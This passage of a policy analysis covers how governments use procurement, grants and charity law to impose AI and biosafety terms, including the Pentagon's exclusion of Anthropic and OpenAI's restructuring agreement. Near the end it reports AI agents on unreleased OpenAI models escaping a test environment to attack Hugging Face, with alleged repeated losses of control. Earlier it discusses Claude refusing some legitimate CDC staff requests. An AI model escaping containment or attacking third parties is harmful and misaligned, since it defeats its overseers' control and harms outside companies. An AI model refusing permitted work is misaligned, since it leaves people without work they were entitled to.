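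The rules on foreign ownership and control exempt fully open models, whose developers publish the code and training data as well as the weights (the numbers that determine a model's behaviour). Models whose developers publish only the weights do not qualify. A company that downloads such a model may have no contract with its developer in which to include the required terms.

The clause overrides the seller's policies and terms of service where they conflict. That includes terms a user accepts by clicking a button, so an employee cannot waive the government's protections while installing a chatbot. The clause can also override a conflicting safety rule in the seller's usage policy.

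### How GSA cut back the "unbiased AI principles"

The clause also had to deal with *Preventing Woke AI in the Federal Government*, an order President Trump signed in July 2025. The order set out two "unbiased AI principles" for the language models that agencies buy. The first, truth-seeking, requires a model to answer factual questions truthfully and acknowledge uncertainty. The second, ideological neutrality, forbids developers to build partisan or ideological judgments into a model's answers unless the user asks for them or can readily see them. The order required agencies to write both principles into their contracts. If an agency ended a contract because the seller had violated the principles, the seller would pay to remove the model.

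GSA published its first draft of the clause on 6 March 2026, a week after Trump told every agency to stop using Anthropic's products. The draft, *Basic Safeguarding of Artificial Intelligence Systems* (2026), covered all AI, and Jenner & Block's *AI for GSA Contractors* warned that the clause also applied to AI contractors used in their own work. GSA skipped formal rulemaking and released the draft through a routine update to its standing contracts, which left companies only two weeks to comment. It then postponed the clause and extended the comment deadline to 3 April, according to GovWin's *GSA Delays Inclusion of AI Clause in Upcoming MAS Refresh* (2026).

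By summer GSA had narrowed the clause to data in language models, as the title of the Coalition for Common Sense in Government Procurement's *Comments on Proposed GSA Clause, GSAR 552.239-7001* (2026) shows. The June draft still contained the "unbiased AI principles" and a ban on embedding "partisan or ideological judgments". GSA received more than 75 comments that summer, including several objections to the principles.

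The final clause mostly drops the phrase, along with the ban. The contractor must instead use "reasonable efforts" to make the model prioritise accuracy, scientific inquiry and objectivity when users ask for facts, and the model must acknowledge uncertainty where reliable information is incomplete or contradictory. That wording comes almost directly from the order's first principle, truth-seeking. GSA softened that requirement and removed the explicit rule on neutrality.

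The change makes the duty easier to apply. Reviewers can usually agree on whether a model got a date wrong, but may never agree on whether its answer about abortion was neutral. A seller can also document its efforts, but could hardly promise that a model would never produce a partisan sentence.

Another part of the clause still covers neutrality, however. The government may run automated assessments of the model for "bias, truthfulness, safety, unsolicited ideological content", and any other factor it chooses, and it may suspend use of the model at any time. In the June draft, a suspension lasted only until the seller had fixed the problem. An official who dislikes a model's politics can therefore still test for them and suspend its use without showing that the seller broke a rule.

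Sellers did gain some protection on cost. If the government ends an order because of the contractor's failure, the contractor is liable for decommissioning costs only up to 25 percent of the order's value.

### Safety testing and later changes

The clause leaves testing to the buyer. It does not appear to require a seller to test its model for safety before delivery, meet any safety threshold or publish test results. An agency that must test a high-impact model from outside now has a contractual right to do so, but it needs the staff to use that right.

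The most useful safety term, which Meta's settlement lacked, requires a contractor to tell the government within seven days about a material change that weakens the model's guardrails, makes its answers more biased or less truthful, or degrades its performance. But the contractor initially decides whether a change is material, and a benefits office could use the weakened model for a week before hearing about it.

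GSA can change these terms quickly because it issued the clause as a *class deviation*, a standing instruction to depart from its published purchasing regulation. According to GSA (2026), its staff must follow the deviation instead of the regulation and could use the new clause even before it took effect. Officers may also add the clause to existing contracts at their discretion. The clause remains policy until GSA withdraws it or completes a formal rulemaking with public comment, for which it has set no dates. Until then, GSA could restore the neutrality rule or add a testing duty by issuing a new version.

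### How the Pentagon and Anthropic fell out

American defence and intelligence agencies have used Claude since 2024. In July 2025 the Department of Defense, which now calls itself the Department of War, awarded Anthropic a two-year agreement worth up to $200 million. Judge Rita Lin's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026), from the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California, gives the fullest account of what followed.

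Anthropic's policy for military users already banned mass surveillance of Americans and lethal autonomous warfare. It allowed many other uses, including offensive cyber operations. The bans existed only in the contract. Anthropic had no technical way to enforce them and could not see how the Pentagon was using the model.

In autumn 2025 the Pentagon and Anthropic began discussing whether to put Claude on GenAI.mil, the Pentagon's AI platform. The Pentagon asked Anthropic to remove all its restrictions and accept a term permitting "all lawful uses". Anthropic gave up most of them but refused to drop the two on surveillance and autonomous weapons. Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, argued that AI enables kinds of surveillance that existing law was not written to address, and that Claude was not reliable enough for autonomous weapons, given the harm a mistake could cause. Amodei also offered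 several times to help the Pentagon move to another supplier.

On 9 January 2026 the defense secretary, Pete Hegseth, ordered officials to put an "any lawful use" term in every AI contract. On 24 February he gave Anthropic three days to accept the term. If the company refused, he would designate it a *supply chain risk*, a label meant for suppliers who might sabotage military systems, or he might invoke the Defense Production Act to make it supply Claude without the limits. The two threats are hard to reconcile, since the first treats the company as a danger to national security and the second treats it as essential to national security.

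Anthropic refused publicly on 26 February. The next day Trump ordered every federal agency to stop using its products, and Hegseth announced that no military contractor could do any business with the company. Formal designations under two laws followed, dated 3 March. Under Secretary Emil Michael had both negotiated with Anthropic and written the memo calling it a threat. On 4 March he emailed the company that the two sides were "very close here".

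### Two laws and two rulings

Anthropic had to challenge the designations in different courts. *Anthropic Challenges the Pentagon's Supply Chain Risk Determination* (Hickey, 2026) explains that under the newer law, a company has 60 days to take its case directly to the federal appeals court in Washington, D.C. Anthropic took its other claims to Judge Lin in San Francisco.

| | San Francisco | Washington, D.C. |
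|---|---|---|
| Law behind the designation | A 2010 law on military procurement, 10 U.S.C. 3252 | The Federal Acquisition Supply Chain Security Act of 2018 |
| Whose interference counts | That of "an adversary" | That of "any person" |
| Decision | Unlawful, 27 August 2026 | Upheld 2 to 1, 25 September 2026 |
| Claim of retaliation for speech | Anthropic won | Anthropic lost |

Lin began with the 2010 law's definition of a supply chain risk, which is the risk that an adversary may sabotage or subvert a national security system. She read this as aimed at hidden acts, such as planting malicious code. Anthropic, by contrast, had stated its terms openly and refused to change them.

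The government failed to support its claim of a technical threat during the case. Michael's memo claimed that Anthropic could disable or alter Claude in the middle of an operation. The government did not dispute Anthropic's evidence that a deployed model does not change and that the company cannot access it. The Pentagon and its cloud providers also test each new version before using it. The government then argued that Anthropic might secretly "poison" a future version. Lin replied that many software suppliers could try the same thing, and that the government had no specific reason to suspect Anthropic.

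Hegseth had also skipped steps that Congress requires. The law permits a designation only if less intrusive measures are not reasonably available, and the secretary must explain to congressional committees which alternatives the department considered. Hegseth's letters contained no such explanation. Ending the contract would have been an obvious alternative, and Anthropic had offered to help.

Lin also held that the government had punished Anthropic for criticising it, in breach of the First Amendment, and had given the company no chance to respond, in breach of due process. The government's own documents supported the first finding, since Michael had written in his memo that the risk grew when Anthropic acted in an "increasingly hostile manner through the press". The government conceded that no statute authorised its ban on contractors doing any business with Anthropic. Lin blocked the designation,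 the ban and Trump's order to agencies, but left the Pentagon free to choose another supplier.

The government argued that it would have seen the same risk if Anthropic had refused in silence. Its concern about needing Anthropic's permission was stronger than its argument about hidden sabotage. Michael testified that, at a meeting in December 2025, Anthropic's leaders said the Pentagon would have to call the company in real time for permission to go beyond one of its limits. Lin treated this as an offer of flexibility, which it may have been, but a commander could reasonably refuse to depend on a phone call. In *AFPI Responds to Federal Court's Ruling*, Thayer (2026), who also filed a brief supporting the Pentagon, makes a broader argument. He accepts that a company may criticise the government or decline its business, but objects to a supplier of critical AI keeping control over lawful military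 uses.

The appeals court in Washington was more receptive to the government. In April it refused to suspend the other designation while it heard the case. It weighed a "relatively contained risk of financial harm to a single private company" against interference with the military during an active conflict, according to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*. Bloomberg Government's *Appeals Court Skeptical Anthropic Can Block US Supply-Risk Label* (2026) reports that at the May hearing, two of the three judges suggested that AI's unpredictability and the government's distrust of the supplier were enough to justify the designation.

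The same two judges formed the majority in the D.C. Circuit's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War* (2026). Judge Gregory Katsas wrote that Hegseth had stayed within the 2018 act and the Constitution, because weighing the risks of a new technology was part of the secretary's job. He cited the "deeply sobering prospect of overly constrained AI models shutting down unexpectedly" and causing operations to fail, according to Reuters' *US appeals court upholds Pentagon's blacklisting of Anthropic* (2026). The majority also rejected the claim that the Pentagon had retaliated against Anthropic for its views.

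This concern about shutdowns remains despite some of Lin's findings. A model trained to refuse certain tasks could refuse one during a battle even if its maker had no access to it. But the Pentagon can test for such refusals by giving the model realistic tasks before deployment, as it already does. If it finds too many, it can decline to use the model without declaring the maker a security risk.

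The difference between the statutes explains part of the disagreement. The 2018 act does not require an adversary, and it extends beyond sabotage to anyone who might "otherwise manipulate" a product. That wording makes it much easier for the government to argue that the act covers a supplier that openly restricts its product. Frazier (2026) objects in *Why Anthropic Is Asking for a Rehearing En Banc* that the majority relied on a dictionary for key parts of its ruling, when Congress's own words describe different threats. Judge Karen Henderson's dissent also depended on the act's definition of a supply chain risk, which she evidently thought Anthropic did not meet.

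The wording does not explain why only one of the two courts found retaliation. The same First Amendment applies in both courts, and both designations arose from the same dispute.

The two courts also differed over notice. The 2018 act normally gives a company notice and time to respond before an agency excludes it, but an agency can act first if there is an urgent national security need. Hegseth used this exception, and the majority found that lawful. Anthropic (2026) told the court that it received the formal determination on 19 March, 16 days after the document was dated. The claim of urgency is hard to reconcile with Michael's email of 4 March, or with the Pentagon's plan to keep using Claude for up to six months.

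On 13 October Anthropic asked the full appeals court to rehear the case. It argues that the decision lets the secretary exclude a contractor "absent any evidence of hostility or bad motive", according to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Seeks D.C. Circuit Rehearing on Pentagon Label* (2026). The court had not answered by 20 November, when Morse predicted in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic's Case Next?* (2026) that it would probably agree to rehear the case. Morse cites three major cases since 2018 in which the court reversed rulings that favoured the executive.

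For now, the Pentagon can keep Claude out of its systems, including those that contractors supply. Other agencies can still use Anthropic's products. By April, the National Security Agency and NASA had reportedly begun deploying Anthropic's newer Mythos model, which the company was offering for defensive cybersecurity.

### What exclusion adds to losing a contract

The $200 million agreement was small for Anthropic. Spread over two years, it was worth at most $100 million a year. The company put its annualised revenue at $14 billion in February 2026, so the agreement accounted for no more than about 0.7 percent:

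$100 million ÷ $14 billion ≈ 0.7%

Anthropic could afford to lose the contract, and its offer to help the Pentagon switch suppliers suggests it was prepared to. If that had been the only penalty, the Pentagon would have had little leverage over the company's safety terms.

Exclusion made Anthropic's refusal far more expensive. The company told Lin that the government's measures, if fully enforced, would cut its revenue from defence contractors and similar clients by 50 to 100 percent and its total 2026 revenue by "multiple billions of dollars". Even a loss of $2 billion would be 20 times the agreement's yearly maximum. Anthropic's estimate assumes that both the ban on contractors and Trump's order to agencies took effect. Lin has blocked both, so the designation that survives should cost the company much less.

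The designation may still do more harm than its legal reach would suggest. During the San Francisco case, the Justice Department accepted that the designation at issue there would not stop military contractors from using Claude for other customers, or even as a general tool to write software for a national security system, according to Wiley's *Developments in Anthropic Challenges to Department of War Supply Chain Risk "Designation"*. Yet after the ruling in Washington, lawyers at Blank Rome suggested that contractors consider dropping Anthropic's products entirely, according to Law360's *What Anthropic Security Ruling Means For Gov't Contractors*. A contractor that earns most of its money from the Pentagon has little reason to test what the designation allows. Before Lin first intervened, more than a hundred business customers had contacted Anthropic with doubts about working with it.

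The threat also affects companies outside the dispute. CCIA's *D.C. Circuit's Anthropic Decision Expands the Range of Activities* (2026) warns that the ruling widens what counts as a supply chain risk and leaves contractors uncertain. CCIA, a technology trade association, filed a brief supporting Anthropic, so its alarm is unsurprising, but the concern is sound. A supplier negotiating over a safety limit now has to consider what the Pentagon might do to the rest of its business if the talks fail.

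A company probably cannot use the coercion rule from the Medicaid case against this kind of pressure, and it cannot demand that the government buy from it. Its main defences are the limits in the exclusion statutes and the First Amendment, on which the two courts disagree.

### How the buyer's aims shape the terms

GSA requires sellers to report weaker guardrails, and the Pentagon demanded that a seller give up two of its limits. Both used the government's power to choose what it buys and on what terms. A later defense secretary could use that power to require human approval before any AI-assisted strike and threaten to exclude a company that refused. The threat would be credible if the ruling in Washington stands, and some people who dislike the ruling might welcome the threat.

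The Pentagon's strongest argument for an "any lawful use" term is democratic accountability. Voters can remove a president and Congress can change the law, but neither can choose or remove the people who set a software company's policies. A supplier's safeguards can also obstruct legitimate work. In 2025 the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention used the ordinary commercial version of Claude, which refused some staff requests until Anthropic and its partners fixed the problem.

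The argument is weaker where the law has not kept up with the technology. An agency can buy location records, browsing histories and public posts, and a language model can combine them into a profile of almost anyone. If no statute forbids that, a promise to use the model lawfully does not prevent it. Anthropic's contractual ban would have covered this use, though the company could not have seen a violation.

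One seller's limits also do little if a rival will accept the work without them. On the day the Pentagon broke with Anthropic, OpenAI announced its own deal to supply the department. In a memo that later leaked, Amodei dismissed the deal's safeguards as "safety theater". Congress could settle the matter by legislating on both surveillance and autonomous weapons, with rules that would apply whichever company's model the Pentagon bought.

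## Conditions on laboratories: biosafety and OpenAI

Anthropic could afford to lose its Pentagon contract, but few university biology laboratories could do without their grants. For 50 years the National Institutes of Health (NIH), the main federal funder of medical research, has used grants to impose safety rules on genetic engineering. OpenAI does not depend on grants. The two state attorneys general who negotiated safety terms with it in 2025 had leverage because it began as a charity.

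### How one grant binds a whole institution

NIH first issued its *Guidelines for Research Involving Recombinant or Synthetic Nucleic Acid Molecules* in 1976. Scientists had recently learned to join DNA from different organisms, and some feared they would accidentally create a dangerous microbe. The Guidelines bind an institution because NIH includes them in its grants policy, which is a term of every award, though they are neither a statute nor a regulation.

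According to NIH's *Public Health Security*, if an organisation receives NIH support for any research of this kind, the Guidelines cover all such research there, whoever pays for it. Suppose a university has an NIH grant to modify yeast, and a drug company pays another professor there to modify a flu virus. The flu project must follow the Guidelines because of the yeast grant.

A biotechnology company that receives no NIH support for recombinant DNA research can ignore the NIH Guidelines unless another law applies them. Cambridge, Massachusetts, passed an ordinance in 1977 that extended them to every laboratory in the city doing this research.

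Each covered institution must have a biosafety committee of at least five people, including two with no other connection to the institution. According to NIH's *Research Involving Recombinant or Synthetic Nucleic Acid Molecules*, the committee checks that the procedures, staff and facilities for an experiment are adequate. The riskiest experiments, such as making a microbe resistant to a drug that doctors use against it, also need NIH's approval. Many others need only the committee's approval, and some can begin as soon as the researcher notifies the committee.

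The University of Oregon's *Guide to the NIH Guidelines for Research* (2026) advises researchers who are unsure which category applies to register the experiment anyway. Federal agencies have no similar general rule for when they are unsure whether their AI is high-impact.

Most committee members work for the institution they supervise, which has an interest in avoiding delays to research. But unlike Facebook's privacy assessors under the 2012 order, they understand the experiments and can visit the laboratory. An AI company could set up a similar committee, with outside members, to approve its riskiest tests before they start.

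### Breaches and unreported accidents

Like other grant agencies, NIH normally lets an institution correct a problem first, unless public health requires faster action. A 2008 version of NIH's policy, *Enforcement Actions*, also allows closer monitoring, special conditions on a grant and a temporary bar on new awards. For a breach of the Guidelines, NIH can suspend or end funding for all of an institution's genetic engineering research, not only the project at fault. It can also require the institution to get NIH's approval before starting any such project. Requiring approval is easier to use than ending grants, because it slows careless researchers without closing their laboratories.

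NIH can act on a breach only if it learns of it. Institutions must report their own serious accidents and violations, so enforcement can fail if a biosafety committee never meets or a university hides an infection. In 2004 the Sunshine Project, a group that campaigned against biological weapons, asked several hundred of these committees for their minutes. It reported that many refused, sent heavily redacted pages or had barely met.

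The Sunshine Project also helped to uncover an unreported laboratory infection at Texas A&M University. A worker there caught brucellosis, a bacterial disease, in 2006, and the university did not report it to federal regulators until the group pursued the records a year later. The government suspended the university's research on dangerous pathogens, and the university paid $1 million in 2008. Both sanctions came under separate legislation on *select agents*, which are pathogens and toxins listed as especially dangerous. That legislation applies whether or not a laboratory has a grant.

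These cases are old, and they do not show how often institutions comply today. Outsiders can now check more easily, because NIH requires institutions to post the minutes of all committee meetings held since 1 June 2025. Institutions may still redact the minutes, and an accident will appear in them only if somebody reported it to the committee. A private AI company does not have to answer public records requests, so a similar committee there would need a publication rule from the start.

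### Screening orders for synthetic DNA

Researchers can order DNA by sending a supplier the sequence they want. In 2002 scientists used synthetic DNA to make poliovirus. According to *The Evolution of the United States Nucleic Acid Screening Policies* (Epstein, Williams and Sharkey, 2026), companies and the government then developed safeguards in a series of reactive steps. The US health department issued voluntary guidance on screening orders in 2010.

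In April 2024 the White House Office of Science and Technology Policy made screening of synthetic DNA orders a condition of federal life sciences funding. Under ASPR's *2024 OSTP Framework for Nucleic Acid Synthesis Screening*, funded researchers could buy synthetic DNA, or machines that make it, only from companies that followed the framework. According to a forum post, *White House publishes framework for Nucleic Acid Screening*, suppliers had to attest that they screened customers and the sequences they ordered, reported suspicious orders to the FBI and kept records.

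President Biden's 2023 order on AI had called for the framework. An AI model might help someone design a dangerous virus, but that person would still have to make it, and would probably need to order DNA to do so. Screening can catch the order whichever model the person used, even one downloaded from the internet that no company can monitor.

The condition legally bound the buyers, but it was aimed at the suppliers. AEI's *Why Universal Gene Synthesis Screening Protects American Biotech* argues that a general mandate would shut companies that refuse to screen out of the world's largest market for synthetic DNA. A funding condition has part of the same effect because a supplier that wants orders from American universities has to set up screening and will probably use it for other customers too. But a supplier that does not want those orders can skip screening and still sell to people without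 grants, and a person planning an attack would look for such a supplier.

Checking was also weak because the framework relied on suppliers' own attestations. In June 2025 the Engineering Biology Research Consortium, a research network, recommended in *Nucleic Acid Synthesis Screening elements of EO 14292* (Mackelprang, 2025) that grant terms require researchers to use suppliers whose screening had passed a third-party test. A tester could order disguised fragments of a dangerous sequence and see whether the supplier objects.

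By then the framework's future was uncertain. Agencies were due to start applying it in late April 2025, but on 5 May President Trump ordered the science office to revise or replace it within 90 days, by 3 August. According to Legis1, the Congressional Research Service still could not determine in July 2026 whether that had happened. The Johns Hopkins Center for Health Security explains that the 2024 framework also included a review of which sequences suppliers should treat as dangerous, due to finish by 13 October 2026. That date has passed, and the government does not appear to have published a replacement framework.

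The delay is not due to opposition to the idea. Trump's AI Action Plan of July 2025 recommended the same funding condition, with real enforcement instead of attestations. GEN's *Open Letter* (2026) reports that researchers, technologists, security experts and former White House officials have since asked for a screening mandate in a letter. A statute could cover every supplier and customer in the country, and would stay in force while officials rewrote the technical details.

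### Why OpenAI needed two attorneys general

OpenAI began in 2015 as a Delaware nonprofit whose mission was to ensure that artificial general intelligence, roughly AI that can match people at most work, benefits all of humanity. It later created a for-profit arm to raise money. In December 2024 it proposed to let the for-profit arm control its own operations, while the nonprofit pursued charitable projects in fields like health and education.

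A charity cannot simply give its assets to investors. In Delaware the attorney general represents a nonprofit's beneficiaries, which the Delaware Department of Justice's *AG Jennings completes review of OpenAI recapitalization* (2025) describes as "all of humanity" in OpenAI's case. California's attorney general supervises charities that operate or hold assets in the state, even if they incorporated elsewhere. Either official could have sued to block OpenAI's restructuring. A long case would have put OpenAI's funding at risk, because the investment company SoftBank could have halved a planned $40 billion investment if OpenAI had not restructured by the end of 2025.

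OpenAI dropped its original plan in May 2025 and agreed to keep the nonprofit in control. California signed a memorandum of understanding on 27 October, and Delaware issued a statement of no objection the next day. California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, told Fortune (2025) that the state would "not be in court opposing" the revised plan. The nonprofit became the OpenAI Foundation, and the business became a *public benefit corporation*, a for-profit company whose directors must weigh a stated public purpose against shareholders' interests. The foundation held about 26 percent of the corporation, a stake worth $130 billion, according to CalMatters' *OpenAI just cut a deal with California* (2025).

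### The safety terms

The California Department of Justice's *Memorandum of Understanding* (2025) works as a settlement agreement. Its main safety terms are listed below, and most of them also appear in Delaware's statement.

| Subject | What OpenAI agreed to | What is missing |
|---|---|---|
| Directors' duty | On safety and security, the company's directors may consider only the mission, not shareholders' profits | The same rule for other decisions, such as lobbying |
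| Safety committee | A committee of the foundation oversees safety in development and deployment, and can halt a release even if OpenAI's risk thresholds would allow it | A public definition of its full powers |
| Committee chair | The chair stays off the company's board but can attend its meetings and receives its safety information | The same independence for the other members |
| Information | Senior executives are available to meet California officials every quarter, and some foundation directors twice a year | A right to inspect models or test results |
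| Notice | California gets 21 days' notice before the foundation consents to changes in the company's control or mission, or a move out of the state | A duty to report accidents |
| Remedies | A San Francisco court settles disputes | A monitor and set penalties |

The directors' duty departs from ordinary company law. It should protect a director who votes to delay a profitable model. But a breach would be hard to prove, because a director who approves a risky release can argue that wide access to AI benefits humanity. Not For Private Gain's *Statement on OpenAI's Restructuring* (2025), by former OpenAI staff and outside advocates, recommends that the attorneys general require the committee to record its reasons in writing when it makes each important decision. A court would then at least have those reasons to examine.

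The statement calls the outcome a "substantial improvement" on OpenAI's first proposal, but says part-time directors are unlikely to be able to oversee the company without full-time staff of their own. It also points out that the other shareholders can remove up to a third of the directors in any year by a two-thirds vote. A director who puts safety first too often could therefore lose the seat.

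The two boards consist almost entirely of the same people, so the foundation's directors mostly supervise themselves. Robert Weissman of the advocacy group Public Citizen told The Philadelphia Inquirer (2025) that the nonprofit's control was "illusory" because it had never imposed its values on the business. The nonprofit's board did try once, dismissing the chief executive, Sam Altman, in November 2023, but it reinstated him within days after staff and investors revolted. This suggests that a legal power to overrule the company may be unusable when its employees and investors object.

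OpenAI had a year to find a second director who would serve only on the foundation's board. It appointed Paul Christiano, an AI safety researcher, on 9 September 2026, seven weeks before the deadline. That made two such directors out of 11, according to the *OpenAI Report Card*, a critical assessment by advocates. The report card also states that the memorandum requires the foundation to staff its safety committee properly, but the memorandum contains no such term. California could have asked for a staffing requirement, with a minimum budget that an outsider could check.

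Some of OpenAI's promises are too vague to enforce. It agreed to "continue to undertake measures to mitigate risks to teens and others", which almost any measure would satisfy. The foundation's control of the company depends on a special class of shares, which its directors may give up. The memorandum has no end date, but OpenAI and a later attorney general could cancel it by written agreement, without a judge's approval.

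### The Hugging Face attack and California's lawsuit

In July 2026, AI agents running on experimental OpenAI models got out of a test environment and attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. The attack involved hundreds of agents and lasted about two and a half days, according to the California Department of Justice's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief*. OpenAI has said it learned of the attack from Hugging Face.

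The safety committee's clearest power is over releases, so it did not apply to these models, which OpenAI had not released. The committee also oversees development, so it could have demanded better containment. It is unclear whether OpenAI needed the committee's approval to run the tests. The memorandum gives the committee an approval right "consistent with current practice". A 2024 board document describes the committee's authority more fully, but OpenAI had still not published it a year later.

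California subpoenaed OpenAI at the end of September (California Department of Justice, *As Part of Ongoing Investigation, Attorney General Bonta Serves Investigative Subpoena*, 2026). Delaware also served a subpoena, as Baker (2026) reported in *Delaware DOJ launches probe of OpenAI following Hugging Face hack*. On 16 November, California Attorney General Bonta sued the foundation and the company. The complaint alleges that OpenAI knowingly tested dangerous models without adequate safeguards and misled the public about its precautions. It also alleges that OpenAI admitted losing control of its agents more than 80 times during testing but refused to give investigators details of all the incidents.

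Barmann (2026) reports in *California AG Sues OpenAI For 'Public Nuisance,' Lack of Oversight* that OpenAI's spokesperson replied that the suit "appears to single out OpenAI" for a problem every major AI laboratory has identified, and that the company had engaged constructively with the state. Problems at other laboratories do not answer the charge that OpenAI ignored its own internal policies, though the state will have to prove that charge.

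The complaint's title page cites California's laws on unfair competition and public nuisance, not the memorandum. Those laws offer the state more, because unfair competition law carries civil penalties and a judge who finds a nuisance can order OpenAI to remove the danger. The memorandum mostly governs who makes decisions at OpenAI, so California would struggle to show that a badly contained test breached it. The memorandum did not prevent the suit, because both sides reserved their rights in other litigation.

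The information terms also seem to have been too weak. California was entitled to quarterly meetings and "timely information" about OpenAI's operations, yet it had to subpoena OpenAI about the incidents, and says the answers were inadequate. Neither state appears to have gone to court over the restructuring terms themselves. If OpenAI settles the new case, California could demand a consent decree with terms it did not obtain in 2025, including containment standards, prompt reports of accidents and a monitor.

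California has also had a statute on advanced AI since January 2026. It applies to OpenAI and other large developers, whereas the 2025 memorandum binds only OpenAI. In September, a watchdog called the Midas Project alleged that OpenAI had broken the statute by not publishing promised assessments of risks such as losing control of a model (Forlini, 2026, *OpenAI may have violated California’s AI safety law with latest model releases*).

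### Leverage over companies that do not need grants

The attorneys general had unusual leverage over OpenAI because a charity controlled it and needed their cooperation by a deadline. Google, Meta and Anthropic have never been charities. Even with OpenAI, most of that leverage disappeared when the states agreed not to object. A company is also vulnerable for a while when it sells shares to the public. *42 state AGs probe OpenAI days after IPO filing* (Stan, 2026) reports that 42 state attorneys general were investigating OpenAI within days of its confidential filing for a share sale. But these moments are rare, and the company usually chooses when they happen.

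A grant would offer much less. If 26 percent of OpenAI was worth $130 billion in 2025, the whole company was worth about $500 billion:

$130 billion ÷ 0.26 = $500 billion

A $100 million grant, enormous for a university department, would have been 0.02 percent of that. If OpenAI disliked the conditions, it could have refused the grant and raised the same sum from investors, and the state would have gained no control over it.

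Large AI companies need other things from governments, however, and some of these could carry safety terms.

The government gives researchers access to supercomputers and other computing resources, partly through the National Artificial Intelligence Research Resource. It could attach testing rules to that access and, like NIH, apply them to all similar research at the researchers' institution. The rules would reach universities and perhaps small companies, but not the largest AI companies, which own or rent their computers.

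In January 2025 President Biden ordered agencies to lease federal sites for AI data centres, with terms on security and on evaluating the models that companies developed there. Trump revoked the order in July 2025 but kept the policy of offering federal land. A lease can run for decades and bind each new tenant, so its terms could outlast an administration, but a company can build on private land instead.

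**Energy permits.** A data centre cannot operate without electricity, so officials who can refuse a grid connection or a permit for gas turbines have considerable power over it, but their legal authority is narrow. An air-quality regulator can limit a turbine's emissions. If it also required the data centre to test AI models, a judge would probably strike down that condition, much as judges struck down the immigration terms on police grants. A legislature would have to authorise such conditions.

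Many states exempt data centre equipment from sales tax, often in return for investment and jobs. On $10 billion of equipment, a 6 percent sales tax would be $600 million, enough to influence even a very large company. A legislature could make the exemption conditional on an annual outside safety test and recover the tax if the company failed to arrange one. The company would keep needing the exemption because servers need regular replacement, whereas it needs a building permit only once.

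A company can avoid a state's conditions on tax relief by building in another state with weaker ones, so conditions on a federal tax break would be more effective. A data centre's owner may be a landlord with no control over the models its tenants train. The law would then have to make the landlord write the testing duty into each lease, as the federal purchasing clause makes contractors pass on its data rules. Conditions would be harder to impose on existing data centres, because some states have already promised them exemptions for many years.
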